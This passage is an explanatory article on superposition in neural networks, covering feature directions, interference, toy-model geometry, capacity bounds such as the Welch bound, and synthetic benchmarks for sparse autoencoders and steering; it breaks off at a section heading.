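# Sparse superposition and synthetic attribute benchmarks: how networks pack many features into few dimensions, and how recovery and steering are tested

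## Features, directions and the meaning of superposition

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents many separate properties of the input along overlapping directions, and their values can still be read. Researchers are most interested in cases with more properties than dimensions. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to understand networks by breaking them down into components that people can make sense of. If a layer with a thousand dimensions represents ten thousand properties, looking at its numbers one by one will not reveal them.

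An attribute is a property of the input that the maker of a dataset sets or labels, such as past tense or positive sentiment. A feature is a property that a network represents. The two may coincide, but a network can also fail to represent a labelled attribute or represent properties that have no name.

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several without committing to any in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that started the current line of research. One definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". Another counts only properties that humans understand, but a network that predicts protein structure may well learn chemistry that its makers don't yet know. They worked with a third definition,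 in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

### Activations as sums of directions

A list of numbers is also an arrow in space, with one axis for each number. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by the feature's value. In symbols, for an input x and d features,

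h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

where h(x) is the activation, fⱼ(x) is the value of feature j on that input, and wⱼ is the direction of feature j.

In an invented example, a layer with two dimensions represents three features: French, past tense and positive sentiment. Their directions are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The input is a cheerful French sentence in the present tense, with French at strength 2, past tense at 0 and positive sentiment at 1. The activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

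The simplest way to read a feature back is to take the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

| Feature | Direction | True value | Dot-product reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 2 | 2.6 |
| Past tense | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Positive sentiment | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.2 |

All three readings are too high. The sentiment direction overlaps the other two, so an active sentiment feature adds 0.6 to the reading for French and 0.8 to the reading for past tense, although the sentence contains no past tense. This false signal is called interference. The directions for French and past tense are at right angles, so neither feature affects the other's reading.

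Part of the evidence that real networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" leads to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues also argue that most of a network's computation is linear, and that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. The features themselves can still be complicated. Whether a sentence is in French, for example, is a complicated function of its letters. Under the hypothesis, only the last step, from the values of the features to the activation, is linear.

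The weak version of the hypothesis, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts it, is that some features are approximately directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. A known problem for the strong version comes from work by Engels and colleagues, in which language models represent days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes rather than as single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites this work and points out that claims about superposition need only the weak version to hold for the features under study.

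### The two conditions

Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" simply for more features than dimensions. The survey adopts a more demanding definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Interference. The direction of every feature in the set overlaps the direction of at least one other feature in the set. Formally, for each i there is some j ≠ i with ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ ≠ 0, where the brackets stand for the dot product.
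2. Recoverability. One and the same readout, meaning any procedure that estimates feature values from an activation, recovers every feature in the set to a tolerance ε fixed in advance: R² ≥ 1 − ε for each feature.

The score R² is one minus the ratio of the readout's average squared error on a feature to the variance of that feature's value. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always predicting the feature's average gives 0. Dividing by the variance matters for rare features. Suppose a feature is 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. A readout that always outputs 0 is right 99% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, so its R² is just below zero. A readout that detects nine of every ten occurrences and has no false positives scores about 0.9.

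The three-feature layer meets the first condition, since French and past tense each overlap sentiment. Whether it meets the second depends on the inputs. If at most one feature is ever active, every activation lies along one of three rays, and a readout can identify the ray and measure the activation's length. Recovery is then exact, even though the plain dot product still gives wrong values. If two features can be active together, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from sentiment alone at strength 1, or from French at 0.6 and past tense at 0.8, and no readout can tell these cases apart. The features count as being in superposition only if such coincidences are rare enough to keep the average error within the tolerance. A claim of superposition therefore needs to include which inputs occur, which readouts are allowed and how much error is acceptable, as well as the feature directions.

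Neither condition requires a particular number of features, so two overlapping directions in a layer of a hundred dimensions could satisfy both. Having more features than dimensions forces some overlap, because a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. But the count alone does not show that every feature overlaps another, or that anybody can read the values back. The case worth explaining is a set of features that outnumbers the dimensions and still meets both conditions.

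### Mixed neurons without overlapping directions

People often introduce superposition through polysemanticity, a related phenomenon in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. In this literature, a neuron is one entry of the activation in a layer whose design gives single entries a special role. Polysemantic neurons are common. The Circuits thread, a series of articles on vision models that includes *Zoom In* (2020), describes neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, mentions that Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

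Superposition would explain this, because features that outnumber neurons cannot each have their own neuron. But mixed neurons do not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with a short example. Two features in two dimensions start on separate axes, the first on neuron 1 and the second on neuron 2. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees points the first feature along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1's activation is then 0.71 times the first value minus 0.71 times the second, and neuron 2's is 0.71 times their sum. Both neurons now mix the two features, but the dot product of the directions is still zero, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original values exactly. The layer fails the first condition, so by definition nothing in it is in superposition.

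Whether neurons are mixed depends on the choice of axes, but rotating the axes doesn't change the overlap between directions. In some layers, the axes have very little meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying an invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings, then undoing it in the next set of weights, would give an identical model with completely different individual entries in its embeddings.

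Two more findings give reason for caution about neuron counts. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has room for every feature, because random starting weights place several features on one neuron and training leaves them there. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any real model comes from superposition.

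### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind superposition is older than its use on neural networks. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in the 1990s, describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing can often recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, provided that most entries are zero. Both rely on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active at once.

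Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied this to machine-learned representations. A word such as "bank" has several senses but only one vector. They showed that this vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the word's senses, and that sparse coding can recover approximations of those sense vectors using about 2,000 "discourse atoms", which describe which words tend to appear nearby.

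Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they built on this earlier work, and claimed only to have shown directly that small networks trained on sparse synthetic data come to represent more features than they have dimensions. They said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

The move from data to networks also changed what a dictionary is for. For compressing photographs, any dictionary that rebuilds them well is good enough. Someone who studies a trained network hopes that the dictionary matches features the network already has, which is a much stronger claim than that it rebuilds the data well.

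### Why the answers have to be known in advance

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations using only a few active units from a large set, and one of its units is active on French text. That unit may correspond to one feature of the model, blend two features that usually occur together, or cover only part of a feature. To tell which, the researcher would need a list of the model's features, and no such list exists.

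Accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has found every feature. In the three-feature layer above, the directions for French and past tense are enough to rebuild every activation exactly, so a method that returned only those two would get a perfect reconstruction score but miss sentiment.

Low scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that without the true features, one cannot diagnose why a sparse autoencoder does badly on a language model. Elhage and colleagues said they made synthetic data in 2022 because they otherwise had no ground truth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise argues that one can compute how good a sparse autoencoder really is only on a synthetic model. In such a model, the experimenter chooses the directions and feature values, generates activations from them, and compares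 a method's output with the original directions and values.

This gives certainty, but only about a world that the experimenter made up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept the limitation and describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. The linear representation hypothesis holds in it by construction, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model, and one that succeeds may still fail on a real model.

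### Reading, identifying and steering

Even when the correct answers are known, a method can succeed in different senses. It may allow a feature's value to be read from the activation, identify the feature's direction, or change the network's behaviour by changing the activation along that direction. Using such a change to alter one attribute of the output is called steering. Shi and colleagues treat reading, identifying and steering as separate levels on a six-level scale of claims about features, and insist that success at one does not establish another.

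In theory, reading a feature and steering with it are closely linked. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Park and colleagues gave one definition of the linear representation hypothesis tied to reading and another tied to steering, and proved that a suitably chosen inner product unifies them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise uses "linear" to cover readability, steerability and the additive mixture of directions. Problems arise when the directions have to be estimated from data.

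In the example with three invented features, a collection might contain French texts that are all cheerful and other texts that are all neutral, with past tense equally common in both groups and every active feature at strength 1. A common way to estimate the French direction is to subtract the average activation of the other texts from that of the French texts. Here the result is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Projecting activations onto this vector separates French from non-French texts in the collection without error, but the vector is a wrong estimate of the French direction, and steering with it adds a unit of cheerfulness with every unit of French. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept may be linearly present in a model while the direction estimated from a finite dataset also includes whatever else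 tended to occur with it.

A readout can also recover information that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues discuss a result by Hänni and colleagues on one-layer networks with suitable random weights. For every pair of input features, a linear readout of such a network can detect whether both are active, although the network was never trained to use that information.

Steering can work before anyone has identified the features involved. When Engels and colleagues replaced the part of an activation that lies in the plane of the days or months circle, the model's answers changed on two tasks, which is good evidence that the model uses that plane. Researchers still disagree about whether the circle is a feature in its own right or the result of the layer packing several one-dimensional features together.

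## How sparse features come to share dimensions

The smallest layer with more features than dimensions has one dimension and two features. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so the activation is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Two opposite directions form an antipodal pair.

The readout uses a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

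| True values (f₁, f₂) | Probability | Activation h | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) |

Only the last row is wrong, because the two features cancel and the readout reports both as off. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error is p² for each feature and 2p² in total. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always reporting the second as off would produce a total error of p. At p = 0.05, sharing the dimension produces an error of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from dropping a feature.

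Shi and colleagues, who gave this example, note that sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because it assumes that a layer that drops a feature guesses 0 for it, when the best constant guess is p. With that guess, the error falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 in the example, and sharing has the lower error only when p is below 1/3. The correction hardly matters for rare features. Sharing causes an error only when two rare events happen at once, while dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs.

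Sparse features also need a nonlinear readout to share a dimension well. A linear readout can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p). The covariance of f₁ with h is v, and the variance of h is 2v, so the best linear readout explains v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2 of the variance of f₁, whatever the value of p. The same holds for f₂. At p = 0.05, the best linear readout of f₁ is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only f₁ is on and −0.45 when only f₂ is on. The ReLU readout has an R² of about 0.95 on the same activations.

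The linear readout gains nothing from sharing. It leaves an error of v/2 on each of the two features, or v in total, which is the same error as a layer that drops one feature and guesses its average. A poor score from a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is missing from a layer.

### Three features in a plane

The same method works with three features in two dimensions. Three directions of length 1 can be placed 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Because every overlap is negative, the false signals fall below zero, and a ReLU can remove them without changing the true signal. In the earlier example with French, past tense and positive sentiment, the overlaps were positive and produced false signals above zero.

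If one feature is active at strength t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero, so the readout is exact at any strength. If two features are active at strength 1, the readout for each is 1 − 1/2, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when no features are active.

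A better readout could correct the error on pairs. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and every activation made from at most two features lies in one wedge or on its edge, so its position determines the two strengths. No readout can correct the error on triples, and raising the strength of all three features makes that error larger.

### What training produces

These arrangements came from a pencil, and it is a separate matter whether training would find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a very small network and made-up data. Each input is a list of feature values. A feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list f into a shorter activation h and then tries to rebuild the list:

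h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The network uses the same directions to write features into the activation and to read them out, an arrangement called tied weights. This makes clear which direction belongs to which feature. It is also reasonable when the directions are nearly perpendicular because, as the explainer *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out, Wᵀ would undo W exactly if the directions were perpendicular unit vectors. The bias b is a list of constants that lets the network output an average value for features it does not represent. A negative bias can also cancel small false signals.

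Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters chose:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², added up over the inputs.

Importance represents how much a feature matters to a real task. For example, a detector for floppy ears would have high importance in an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of features and examined the directions the networks learned. One set of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When features were always active, the network gave each of the five most important its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in antipodal pairs, and at high sparsity every feature shared. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions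 behaved similarly. A linear version of the five-dimensional network, identical except that it had no ReLU, represented only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

The linear case is simple enough to write down. Up to details, training the linear network minimises

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. For a linear network, the gain from an extra feature never exceeds the cost of the overlap once the dimensions have run out.

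A ReLU changes the second sum. At high sparsity, most inputs with any active features have only one, so these inputs contribute most of the loss. On such an input, a negative overlap gives an inactive feature a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so it adds no loss. Positive overlaps still add loss, although a negative bias can remove the effect of small ones.

This explains the order in which arrangements appear as sparsity increases. Networks with two dimensions were trained on five features of different importance. When the features were always active, the networks kept two and dropped three. At 80% sparsity, they placed four features in two antipodal pairs, which have no positive overlaps. All five fit only at 90% sparsity, as a regular pentagon.

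The pentagon needs more sparsity because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, both neighbours read 0.31. The network can use a bias to subtract a constant from every reading, which reduces these false readings, and lengthen the feature vectors to bring the active feature's reading back to 1. But if the bias removes the false readings completely, a feature active at strength 0.5 will read only about 0.28.

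### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

A feature can get its own dimension, share one, or drop out. To find where one outcome changes to another, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability of a feature being active from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They called the resulting map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

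On/off features give a rough version of the map. If each feature is on with probability p and the second has importance I relative to the first, the loss is p²(1 + I) when they share the dimension, Ip when the network drops the second, and p when it drops the first. When I is at most 1, sharing gives the lowest loss if p < I/(1 + I). Two equally important features should therefore share if each is on less than half the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, they should share only if each is on for fewer than one input in eleven, and otherwise the network should drop the second. The map is symmetric, so a second feature ten times as important as the first takes the whole dimension unless both are that rare.

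The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement changes where the loss curves of two arrangements cross. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by comparing exact losses for the three candidate arrangements, and found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions.

The diagram shows where training ended up, which need not be the best possible arrangement, and the exact calculation covers only candidates that the experimenters thought of. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published alongside the original paper, that found a missing region. McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without a bias and found that when both features are important and often active, both directions can settle near 1/√2, pointing the same way.

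In this arrangement, the network reconstructs each feature as the average of the two true values. If both features are always active, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for a layer that outputs 0 for one of them. With a bias, the network could output 1/2 for the dropped feature, which would also bring the error to 1/12. The extra region is therefore due in large part to the absence of a bias.

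### Fractions of a dimension

When many features are equally important, they share dimensions in an unexpectedly structured way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at different levels of sparsity, then divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features represented. This ratio fell unevenly as features became sparser, staying at 1 and then at 1/2 over a wide range. At 1/2, the features were arranged in antipodal pairs.

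To look at features one by one, they defined the dimensionality of feature i, meaning the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together lie along its direction. A dropped feature gets a value of 0. If all directions have length 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + the sum of squared overlaps with the other features). In the triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so its value is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

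Individual features clustered at a handful of these fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves to keep as far apart as possible. The solutions are similar because, if every represented feature has length 1 and the bias is zero, training can reduce the loss on inputs with one active feature only by reducing the interference between directions. This amounts to spreading points over a sphere.

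A layer with 30 dimensions divides its features into small groups rather than arranging them all in one large shape. Each group has its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to those of every other group. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an antipodal pair. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. Features in different groups do not interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up when one feature is read.

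Equal importance and equal sparsity are unrealistic, so the experimenters also tested uneven sparsity. They started with five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed how often one of them was active. The other features' directions moved away from that feature's direction when it was more frequent, stretching the pentagon, and moved closer when it was rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon gave way to two antipodal pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the experimenters fit each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

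Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was in some ways "too elegant to be true" and expected part of it to be specific to their toy model. Later work suggests their doubts were justified.

### A different loss, a different geometry

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) used the same fraction as Elhage and colleagues but called it capacity. They proved that the capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most the layer's number of dimensions, so training has to divide a limited total among the features.

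How a network should divide its dimensions among features depends on whether extra capacity brings diminishing returns. Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension to represent them. Splitting the dimension is best if the first half reduces a feature's error more than the second half does. If the second half reduces it more, the network should give the whole dimension to one feature and drop the other. With more features, sharing is optimal only if a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares.

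To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues needed a network they could solve exactly. Theirs does not rebuild its inputs. It has to compute one number, the sum of the squared feature values weighted by their importances vᵢ, using fewer neurons than there are features. The neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

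(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where k is the average of the fourth power of a feature's value, known as its kurtosis. As in the linear network, one sum rewards representing features and the other penalises overlap. What is new is that k sets the exchange rate between them.

The threshold for sharing is a kurtosis of k = 3, the same as a bell curve's. At or below 3, a network does best by giving each feature a whole dimension or nothing, though at exactly 3 other divisions do equally well. Above 3, features of intermediate importance should share dimensions. These are the features with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension.

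Sparsity makes features more likely to share dimensions by raising their kurtosis, k. A feature that is active with probability p, and whose active values are spread evenly on either side of zero, has k = 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and features share if their importance is between about 6% and 100% of λ. In this model, a feature that is never exactly zero but occasionally takes very large values would also have high enough kurtosis to share.

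The threshold is specific to this loss and does not carry over to the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues. There, even features that are active almost half the time can gain from sharing dimensions, because the ReLU deletes negative signals. The threshold also describes the best arrangement, which training may not reach, although Scherlis and colleagues found that trained networks matched their predicted diagram well.

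They then ran both kinds of network with squared, ReLU and GeLU neurons (a GeLU is a smoothed ReLU). The diagrams were broadly similar, with unimportant features dropping out, important ones tending to get their own dimension, and those in between sharing dimensions when features were sparse. But in the network that rebuilds its inputs, many features had a capacity of almost exactly 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, while in the network that computes a sum, capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 with importance. With six features and three dimensions, a feature in the rebuilding network could share its dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which never happened in the other network.

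The largest difference was in the shapes. The summing network produced a single large group in which all the sharing features overlap, with no pentagons or tetrahedra. In such a group, capacity can take any values that add up correctly, but the length of each direction must follow its capacity. The optimum of the summing loss already has this property, so a single large group suits it. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that such a group suits the rebuilding loss less well, and that small separate groups help there because the lengths in one group can change without affecting another.

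The polytopes and the plateau at 1/2 therefore both depend on the loss. This matters for interpreting real networks because one can rotate the axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features if the features sit in small groups, but not if they sit in one large group.

### When interference helps

Both sets of results mostly concern features that occur independently of each other, but features in text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than other passages to mention Christmas.

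Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. They made pairs or larger sets whose members were always active on the same inputs, though with independent strengths. Where there was room, training made the members of a set perpendicular. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the interference was between sets. Three pairs in two dimensions didn't have enough room for this, and the members of each pair ended up in similar directions. Once features were active on more than about 5% of inputs, the two directions merged, and the layer kept only the sum of the pair. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, but they never cancelled each other because they were never active on the same input.

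In this picture, interference is still harmful, and training arranges features to minimize it. Prieto and colleagues argue that the picture is incomplete, because interference from a correlated feature can carry correct information.

In the simplest case, two features always take the same value and are stored in one dimension, along the same direction, each with length 1/√2. The reading for the first feature is half its own value plus half the value of the second, which arrives as interference. Because the two values are equal, the total is correct. More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that if the features vary together so tightly that all their variation fits into the layer's dimensions, the best linear network makes the interference on feature i equal to (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, once averages have been subtracted. Here fᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ is the vector that stores it, so the interference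 supplies the part of the reading that the feature's own direction does not.

Such arrangements also use smaller weights. Representing d features separately takes directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. In the shared arrangement, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors this kind of sharing.

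Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on twelve made-up features with a cyclic pattern, like months that tend to occur with their neighbours. When the ReLU network had fewer than six dimensions, the twelve feature directions followed the circle in the data, as they did in a purely linear network. With six to ten dimensions, the directions formed antipodal pairs instead. With twelve dimensions, they were perpendicular.

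Their next experiments used Bag-of-Words Superposition, a dataset that records which of 10,000 common words appear in each stretch of Wikipedia text. The network has to rebuild that list from an activation with far fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800, the clusters faded, but adding weight decay brought them back, so this result also depends on what training penalises. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle. No two were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, which is impossible in the antipodal example because its features are independent.

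For example, when an input contains only the word "Christmas", the network outputs about 0.2 for that word instead of 1. In real passages, "December" and other related words raise this value, and interference brought it closer to 1 in 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas". When the related words appear without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU usually keep the value at zero. Words connected with the Beatles are a more extreme case, because the network could barely reconstruct them in isolation even though their R² on ordinary text was above 0.5.

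Elhage and colleagues saw features merge, whereas Prieto and colleagues saw them help one another. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier data, every independent way for the features to vary mattered about equally, so a layer that kept only the shared part of a pair could no longer tell its members apart. In word counts, a modest number of shared patterns accounts for much of the variation, so a layer that keeps only those patterns loses less. Even so, many words got no such help from context. In one network with 800 dimensions and a pass mark of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues have no full theory of when each mechanism dominates, and they studied only networks with tied weights.

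Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still landed in the right clusters, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from geometry. A word's direction can sit among the medical terms because the layer has captured what medical passages have in common, even if it has retained very little about the word itself.

A circle is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either how features occur together in the data or what the network computes. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113 on data in which no two numbers occurred together more often than chance, and its representations of the numbers still formed circles. The network needed the sine and cosine of certain angles to do the sum, and plotting those two values against each other draws a circle whether or not any features share dimensions. The researchers propose checking whether a shape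 matches the way features occur together in the data. The months in their word networks do match, but they leave separating the two explanations in more complex, realistic settings to future work.

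## How many features fit, and what it takes to read them back

Small trained networks show that sparse features can share dimensions, but not how many features can fit in a layer of realistic width. Researchers use "capacity" for several different counts, including the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the layer, the number of features whose values a readout can recover, and the number of functions of those features that a network of the same width can compute. These counts grow at very different rates as layers get wider.

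Below, m is the number of dimensions, d is the number of features, and k is the number of features active on one input. The previous section used k for kurtosis.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with m dimensions can hold far more than m directions if they may overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with a standard argument from random directions. They set each entry of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip. The dot product of two such directions is the average of m coin flips worth +1 or −1 each, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2).

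Because d directions form about d²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most d²exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this is below 1, some set of d directions has no such pair. The argument therefore guarantees room for about

d = exp(mμ²/4)

directions. With 768 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.3, the formula gives about 32 million, and doubling the width squares that number. But a stricter limit is expensive. With overlaps of up to 0.2, the formula gives only about 2,200 directions. At 0.1 it gives fewer than ten, which is useless, since 768 perpendicular directions always exist. "Exponentially many" describes how the count grows with width, and it can be a poor guide to any particular layer.

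### The Welch bound

The Welch bound, from 1974, approaches the problem from the other side and gives a minimum for the largest overlap. For directions of length 1, with more features than dimensions,

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

where the maximum runs over all pairs of different features. The proof that Shi and colleagues give starts with a d-by-d table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues (the factors by which the table, used as a matrix, stretches space along certain axes) add up to d. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues differ from zero. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when all m are equal to d/m, and that sum is d²/m.

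The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the table. The diagonal contributes d to this sum, so the squares of the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Their average is therefore at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), and the largest squared overlap is at least the average, which gives the bound. The triangle in the previous section meets the bound exactly, with overlaps of size 1/2.

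For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.035. For a million features it would be only 0.036, because it never exceeds 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. The bound therefore cannot show how many features fit. The smallest achievable overlap keeps rising as features are added, since a large enough set of directions must include two that almost coincide, but the bound does not reflect this. It also applies only to pairs of directions, while an activation is a sum of many. Shi and colleagues add that the bound does not directly limit the error of a nonlinear readout or the network's performance on a task.

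Features can be easy to read even when their directions overlap heavily. A linear readout gives each feature a probe, a vector whose dot product with the activation estimates the feature's value. In the earlier examples, the probe was the feature's own direction, but it can be a different vector. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions, which also serve as the probes. They then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to everything else, to every probe. If both added vectors have length 3, the feature directions overlap by about 0.9, yet each probe still responds almost only to its own feature. The readout requires little overlap between each feature's probe and the other features' directions. This construction needs long vectors, so it fails when directions and probes all have length close to 1.

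### One linear map for every input

Garg and colleagues show that the width needed to read every feature to within an error ε grows nearly as the square of k, the number of active features. This applies when a single set of probes must work for any k active features, with any values between −1 and 1.

The packing argument gives one half of the result. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together add at most ε to any reading. A width of 4k² ln(d)/ε² is therefore enough, by the formula above with μ = ε/k. For a fixed k, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with width.

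The other half shows that no choice of directions and probes does much better. The dot products of every probe with every feature direction form a table whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank (the number of independent rows) is at most m. A theorem by Alon implies that a table with a diagonal near 1 and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that some probe picks up at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of these errors have the same sign, so an input with only k of those features active pushes the reading off by more than ε. The width m must therefore be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k).

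Putting a threshold or a ReLU after each probe doesn't change this growth rate, because if the output separates inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, the probe's raw readings already do. The ReLU in the antipodal example helped in a different way, by making the estimated values more accurate.

### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

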